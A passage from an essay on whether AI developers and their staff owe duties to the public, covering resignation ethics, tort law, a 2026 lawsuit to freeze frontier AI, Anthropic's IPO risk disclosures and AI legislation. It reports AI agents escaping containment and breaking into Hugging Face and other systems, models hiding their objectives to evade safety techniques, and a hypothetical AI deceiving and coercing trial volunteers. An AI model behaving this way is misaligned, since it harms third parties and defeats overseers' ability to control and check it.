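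Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's warning became news. His essay *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) describes former colleagues who feel trapped because less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton thinks even holding progress at its present speed could be a success. He believes researchers can develop the technical means to do this, but that political will and legal protection are missing. Voters are unlikely to create that political will while they can't see what is happening inside the companies, so Benton went to work for METR, which assesses AI risks from outside.

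Benton's argument depends more on the value of the new job than on how wrong the old one was. It is persuasive if outside evaluators can get real power. Karpf cites a critic who thinks that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. If the critic is right, Benton may have had more influence before leaving.

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio (2026) admits that he dismissed warnings for years because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and suspects that others are making the same mistake. He rejects the argument that America must beat China in the AI race, and each American company's belief that only it can be trusted to win. In his view, no company and neither country is ready to safely build the systems they are racing to develop. He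 also thinks that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of releasing the next model.

Safety work could increase the danger. Suppose a team lowers the risk of a new model from 12 percent to 10. If the company would have released the model anyway, the team has done a great deal of good. But if there was a one-in-four chance that the company would have held the model back without the team's work, the risk without the team would have been 0.75 × 12, or 9 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent with it. Bengio's argument is strongest for staff whose work mainly makes a release possible, and weakest for those who can prevent one. He isn't a neutral adviser, since he is also recruiting for LawZero, his own non-profit AI laboratory, but he is open about this.

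### The case for staying

Bengio concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders can test a model before its release, and the results can lead a company to shelve it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If everyone who worries about extinction resigned, only people who don't would be left to make the decisions.

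In some jobs, a good argument for staying is that a replacement would do the work worse, but people can't combine it with the excuse that they are replaceable. An engineer who speeds up training may say that a replacement would do the work nearly as well. A safety researcher who says the same gives up the best reason for staying.

People who stay to prevent something worse can also find it increasingly hard to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman described this trap in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), thinking of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. The more harm an organisation does, the more important it seems to have a decent person inside it, so each new disaster becomes another reason to stay. The physicist Joseph Rotblat saw something similar at Los Alamos. He had joined the atomic bomb project because he feared Germany would build a bomb first, and he left at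 the end of 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up. Almost all his colleagues stayed, even though the German threat that had justified the project was gone. Rotblat later recalled that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some were afraid for their careers.

An employee can guard against this by deciding in advance what would make them resign, and telling someone outside the company who will hold them to it. They might decide to resign if managers overrule a safety team's objection to a release, or if the company drops a promise to the public without giving a good reason. Hirschman also pointed out that people's complaints get more attention when others believe they might leave.

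Employees can stop a company by threatening to leave together, though one resignation seldom does. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. The board agreed to his return within days. Those employees were defending their chief executive rather than the public, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. But staff could use the same power to insist on a safety limit. If employees of all the leading developers made the threat together, none of the companies could object that giving in would let a rival get ahead.

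## Does the law hold developers to a duty towards everyone?

Employees can stop a developer by threatening to leave together. Outsiders can't make them do that, but they can go to court, where a judge can order the developer to pay for harm or to stop causing it. A stranger's chances of winning depend mainly on tort law, the part of private law that covers wrongs between people who may have no contract with each other.

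### Negligence

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to people it has never dealt with. May Donoghue fell ill after drinking ginger beer in Scotland from a bottle that she said contained a decomposing snail. Her friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract to sue on, and she sued the manufacturer. Lord Atkin called the people owed this duty "neighbours", meaning anyone whom an act affects so closely and directly that the person acting ought to have them in mind.

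To win a negligence case, a claimant must usually prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm as a result. American judges have disagreed about how far the duty extends. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), railway guards in New York helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a package out of his arms. Fireworks inside it exploded, and some scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was further down the platform. Most of the judges held that the guards owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen that a small package would endanger her. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes a duty "to the world at large" not to create unreasonable dangers.

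For AI developers, the two views lead to much the same result. A company that has publicly warned that its models could attack almost any computer network can hardly call an attack on a hospital unforeseeable. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, also came close to Andrews's position in its third *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that guides judges but doesn't bind them. Under the *Restatement*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care.

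An English case from 1970 resembles the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Some young offenders were working on an island in Poole Harbour, and the three officers in charge of them went to bed. The boys took a yacht and crashed it into another. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht*, the House of Lords held that the officers owed a duty of care to the owners of nearby boats, since escaping from an island was likely to involve taking one. OpenAI was likewise in charge of agents that it had reason to think might escape. But an AI agent with internet access can reach almost any connected computer, rather than just a few boats, so a developer should have nearly everyone in mind.

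Judge Learned Hand gave a famous test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). If *B* is the cost of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent and *L* the size of the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless when

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people, and each death counts as a loss of ten million dollars. Then *P* × *L* is $80 billion, and a developer would be careless to reject any precaution that removed the risk for less. The developer also couldn't defend itself by pointing out that its rivals took no more care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied such radios. He thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a useful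 device.

However, a negligence claim normally needs actual harm, so people exposed to an extinction risk couldn't sue over the risk alone. Even harm may not be enough, because courts often refuse to award damages for lost time or money when nobody has been hurt and no property has been damaged. Hugging Face's users, for example, might not recover damages for the time they spent replacing access tokens. A claimant must also show what a careful developer would have done differently, and the company holds most of the evidence.

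### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness. In the classic case, *Rylands v Fletcher*, John Rylands hired contractors to build a reservoir for his mill in Lancashire. They found old shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but an English court held that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, but limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

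American courts developed the idea into strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The second *Restatement* listed six factors for identifying them, including how likely and how serious the harm is, whether the activity is common, and whether its value to the community outweighs its dangers. The third *Restatement* dropped value to the community and reduced the test to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

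To escape strict liability, developers could contest the first condition by arguing that reasonable care makes their models safe. But several of their leaders have said publicly that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems. If those leaders repeated this in court, they would concede much of what the claimant has to prove.

The second condition helps them more. Training frontier models looks unusual because only a few companies do it, but more than a billion people use AI. The *Restatement* treats transmitting electricity as common even though only one company in a town may do it, because its wires reach most homes. A court could still distinguish widely used chatbots from an internal test of a hacking model, which involves nobody outside the company.

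Strict liability also fits cases where something dangerous escapes better than cases where someone misuses it. American courts have generally refused to treat selling guns as abnormally dangerous, because the danger comes from what buyers do with them. If a criminal used a rented model to attack someone's network, the victim would probably have to prove that the developer was negligent.

European law is about to become more favourable to some victims. A directive that EU countries must apply from December 9, 2026 makes companies strictly liable when defective software, including AI, injures people, damages their property or destroys their personal data. The victim doesn't have to be a customer. But the directive covers only products put on the market or into service after that date, so it would probably not cover a prototype that escaped from a laboratory.

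### When the loss is larger than the company

Even if courts applied strict liability to every harm from AI, developers would have too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, because no company can pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment proof problem" in 1986.

A real company's money gives an idea of the scale. After reading Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's cash on hand at $131 billion. Imagine a developer with the same amount, whose new model has a one-in-1,000 chance of killing a million people. At ten million dollars per death, the loss would be $10 trillion:

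- The expected harm to the public is $10 trillion × 1/1,000, or $10 billion.
- The developer's expected payment is $131 billion × 1/1,000, or $131 million.

A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would spare the public $10 billion in expected harm, but it would save the developer only $131 million in expected damages. If the disaster would kill 100 million people instead, the expected harm would rise to $1 trillion, while the developer's expected payment would stay at $131 million. If it would cause human extinction, the expected payment would fall to zero because nobody would be left to sue.

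The example exaggerates a little, since the owners would also lose the value of the business. If the whole company were worth $2 trillion, they would lose $2 billion on average, so the safety measure would be worth buying. But a measure costing $3 billion would still not be worth it to them, even though the public would gain more than three times that amount. The company's leaders also have reasons other than money to avoid killing people, but damages are supposed to deter even those who lack such reasons.

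### Making companies pay for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the law treat training and deploying the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous and require developers to carry insurance. His most original suggestion is that courts should award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a system causes a limited harm that could easily have been a catastrophe.

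Weil imagines a company that uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some become seriously ill. A court could order the company to compensate them. But a system that did this might have done something far worse if it had been more capable or had a more ambitious task. Weil would make the company pay for that risk too, even if nobody at the company had acted maliciously. A delivery robot running over someone's foot would not normally justify this extra payment.

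In a simple version of the calculation, let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *H* its cost, *A* the company's assets and *r* the probability of a near miss. Ordinary damages leave out an expected loss of *p* × (*H* − *A*), so the award for a near miss should be

*p* × (*H* − *A*) / *r*.

With the figures above, the missing amount is about $9.87 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 10 percent, the award is about $99 billion, which the company could just afford. The company's average cost of launching the model then matches the expected harm, and the $1 billion safety measure is well worth buying. But if the chance is only 2 percent, the award would have to be about $493 billion, which the company could not pay, and the original problem returns. Weil's proposal therefore works best for dangers that usually cause near misses first.

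The American constitution is a serious obstacle to such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. If the near miss did $10 million of damage, the $99 billion award would be nearly 10,000 times that. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court ruled that juries may not punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case, which makes it even harder to charge for harm those people only might have suffered. A legislature might do better to charge developers a fee for the risk itself.

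Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates for AI differ enormously. A regulator would have the same difficulty, but it could revise its estimate as evidence came in, whereas a jury decides one case with the accident fresh in its mind. And lawsuits deter developers only if victims bring them. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI after the intrusion, and a victim who values a developer's goodwill may never sue.

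Causation is hardest to prove when people misuse a model. An attacker may combine several models with ordinary hacking tools and hide which ones they used, and each developer can say that the attack would have succeeded without its model. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy developed cancer decades later and couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them claim damages from each maker in proportion to its market share. The pills were essentially identical, but one AI model may refuse a request that another carries out, so market share would be a poor guide to how much danger each developer had created.

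If insurance were compulsory, insurers could inspect developers and charge careless ones more. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and no insurer could pay for the largest. American nuclear power has a partial solution in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each reactor's owner buys private insurance, and all the owners contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle any costs beyond that. Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at around ten times that amount.

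Heavy liability could also stop useful work. A developer that pays for all the harm its model does but keeps only part of the benefit may abandon a project that would do more good than harm. For example, it might cancel a cheap medical model that would mainly help people who could never pay much for it. Governments can correct for this by paying for the benefits directly, as they already do with vaccines. Small companies and universities are harder to help, because they may be unable to buy liability insurance at all, which would leave only the richest developers building models.

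### The lawsuit of November 2026

A court can award damages after harm occurs, but it can also issue an injunction ordering a defendant to stop. On November 12, 2026, four American nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

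The nonprofits want the judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than the best ones they had on the day of filing, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones.

The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices and allows injunctions but not damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

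- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
- trying to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying systems that break into other people's computers
- deploying systems that their developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also call these practices a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the health, safety or property of a whole community. This claim comes closer than negligence to a duty to everyone, because the injury is to the public as a whole.

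Private plaintiffs can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so members of the public can't sue merely because AI endangers them. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. That may be enough, because in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer after its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy.

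Much of the evidence comes from the companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites incidents including the July intrusion at Hugging Face, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes the executives. In 2015 Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that "great companies" would come first. Last year Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction".

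These remarks are better evidence of what the executives knew than of how large the danger is. Altman's sounds like a joke, and a chief executive's guess is no more reliable when a lawyer quotes it. But what a company knew can matter a great deal in a nuisance case. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a ruling that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use in homes, in part because they had known it was dangerous. The companies later agreed to pay $305 million.

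The paint was already poisoning children, however, while most of the harm the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds their evidence of safety problems persuasive but thinks the case for this injunction is much harder to make. He points out that people don't fully understand aircraft or medicines either, and use them because they can manage the risks. A judge may also doubt that one state court should decide the future of a global industry, and could instead order something narrower, such as better containment of tests.

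Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to reporters, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no defence filing and no ruling as of November 13. Defendants in California have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so the first responses are due in mid-December at the earliest.

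State governments have also brought cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The judge had not ruled by mid-November. Claims Journal reports that after Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values.

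Developers can also face lawsuits for coordinating to be more cautious. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September case in which the plaintiffs say the companies broke the law by agreeing to slow down.

### What Anthropic told its investors

American companies that sell shares to the public must first tell investors what could go wrong. The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

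Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build or operate it without enough safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended. Its models also do a growing share of its safety research, and their misbehaviour could undermine that research. Anthropic also says that the harm from a catastrophe might be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover.

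Lawyers put almost every conceivable danger into a prospectus, because investors can sue over one that a company left out. A general warning about extinction is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect it. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays the danger down to sound like a normal business. But Anthropic also states that its models are already getting better at evading its safety techniques. If such a model later escaped and hurt someone, Anthropic could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the possibility.

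The warning about insurance also undermines any promise to compensate victims of the worst disasters. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has promised to cover some other parties' losses with no upper limit. It made these promises, called indemnities, in contracts that strangers don't have.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company tells the rest of the public little about the risks to them, and calls for a second prospectus. Investors can at least decide not to buy the shares. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also tells investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position, though the same delay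 might benefit third parties.

Anthropic does have an unusual legal duty to outsiders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue the directors for failing to strike this balance. For a listed company, the stake is 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The farmer in Malawi could not bring such a suit without owning that much stock.

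### Laws in force and bills before Congress

Public law can require precautions before anyone is hurt, and the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 already do so for the largest models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major American proposals, none of which was law as of December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

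| Law or proposal | What developers must do | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | The European Commission, through its AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | California's attorney general | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
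| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Undergo evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | The new regulator | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | The new regulator | The government could refuse or block a release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Admit government evaluators, obey any limits on how fast capabilities grow | The new regulator, and presumably injured third parties | The government could block a dangerous model; developers would be liable for unintended actions against third parties |

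The EU's penalties are much heavier than California's, the other ones now in force. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. A year at that rate would make the maximum European fine about $2 billion, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. SB 53, the California law, counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so the penalty for a violation could be a thousandth of the damage.

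But the European duties mainly apply to models that a company has put on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny notes that the AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act also defines systemic risk by its effects on the European Union, so it protects people elsewhere only as a by-product.

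California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It also gives legal force to their voluntary promises, since a company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty. But the company may still rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days, so the law largely leaves developers to decide how much to promise.

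Neither law lets a member of the public sue a developer for endangering them. The SAFE AI Act would come closest to changing this, by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. That would cover an intrusion like July's even if nobody could prove carelessness. It is also the furthest from becoming law. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start after a delay of 18 months. The MONITOR Act would do more to prevent harm from released models, because a developer would need permission before releasing one.

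All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation, ABC News reports. For now, the main federal arrangement is the White House accord of September 29, in which OpenAI, Anthropic and others agreed to commission outside safety checks. According to EconoTimes, the accord has no binding timetable and no penalty for companies that ignore it.

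### Is it enough to obey the law?

When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it had about 2,200 people on board and lifeboats for 1,178. British law required even fewer lifeboats, because officials had based the rules on much smaller ships and had not updated them. The owners had obeyed the law, but few people would say they had done everything they owed their passengers.

AI law can fall behind the technology because models change in months and legislation takes years. Courts already allow for this. Under the third *Restatement*, a company that complied with a safety statute may still have been negligent, because the statute may set only a minimum. Publishing a framework under SB 53 doesn't make the danger acceptable, since the framework describes how the developer will manage it.

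Obeying a good law would do more to meet a developer's responsibility to society. If an elected legislature debated how much risk to tolerate and an independent regulator checked each model against that limit, a developer that met it could fairly tell its fellow citizens that it had not made the decision alone. It also wouldn't need to worry that rivals under the same law would gain by being less careful. Friedman's view that managers should leave such choices to government would then be quite persuasive. It is much less persuasive when the company lobbied to keep the law weak, or when the people at risk live in countries whose legislatures had no part in the decision.

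### The state's duty to protect

Governments can also fail in their duties. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby slum houses, killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life. The court required states to regulate and supervise dangerous activities and to inform the people at risk. This duty covers private businesses as well as public ones, so a European government that knew of a serious and specific danger from an AI laboratory and did nothing could be violating its people's rights.

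In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the US Constitution does not generally require the state to protect people from private violence. Social workers had received repeated reports that a father was beating his four-year-old son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Given this ruling, Americans probably can't get a court to order the government to restrain AI developers on constitutional grounds, though they can vote for a government that will.

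The state's moral duty to protect people doesn't depend on the constitution. People give up the right to protect themselves by force, even against a laboratory they think may kill them, and in return they are entitled to expect the state to protect them. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) give states a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and give companies a separate responsibility to respect human rights whether or not the state meets its duty. A developer therefore can't excuse recklessness by saying that the government allowed it, and the state must still protect people rather than rely on developers to restrain themselves.

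A state also has duties to people outside its borders. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged crops and forests in Washington State. An international tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may let people use its territory to cause serious injury of this kind in another, and held Canada responsible for a private company's smoke. By the same reasoning, the United States owes the farmer in Malawi some protection from the companies in California. But Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and Malawi cannot make the United States do the same.
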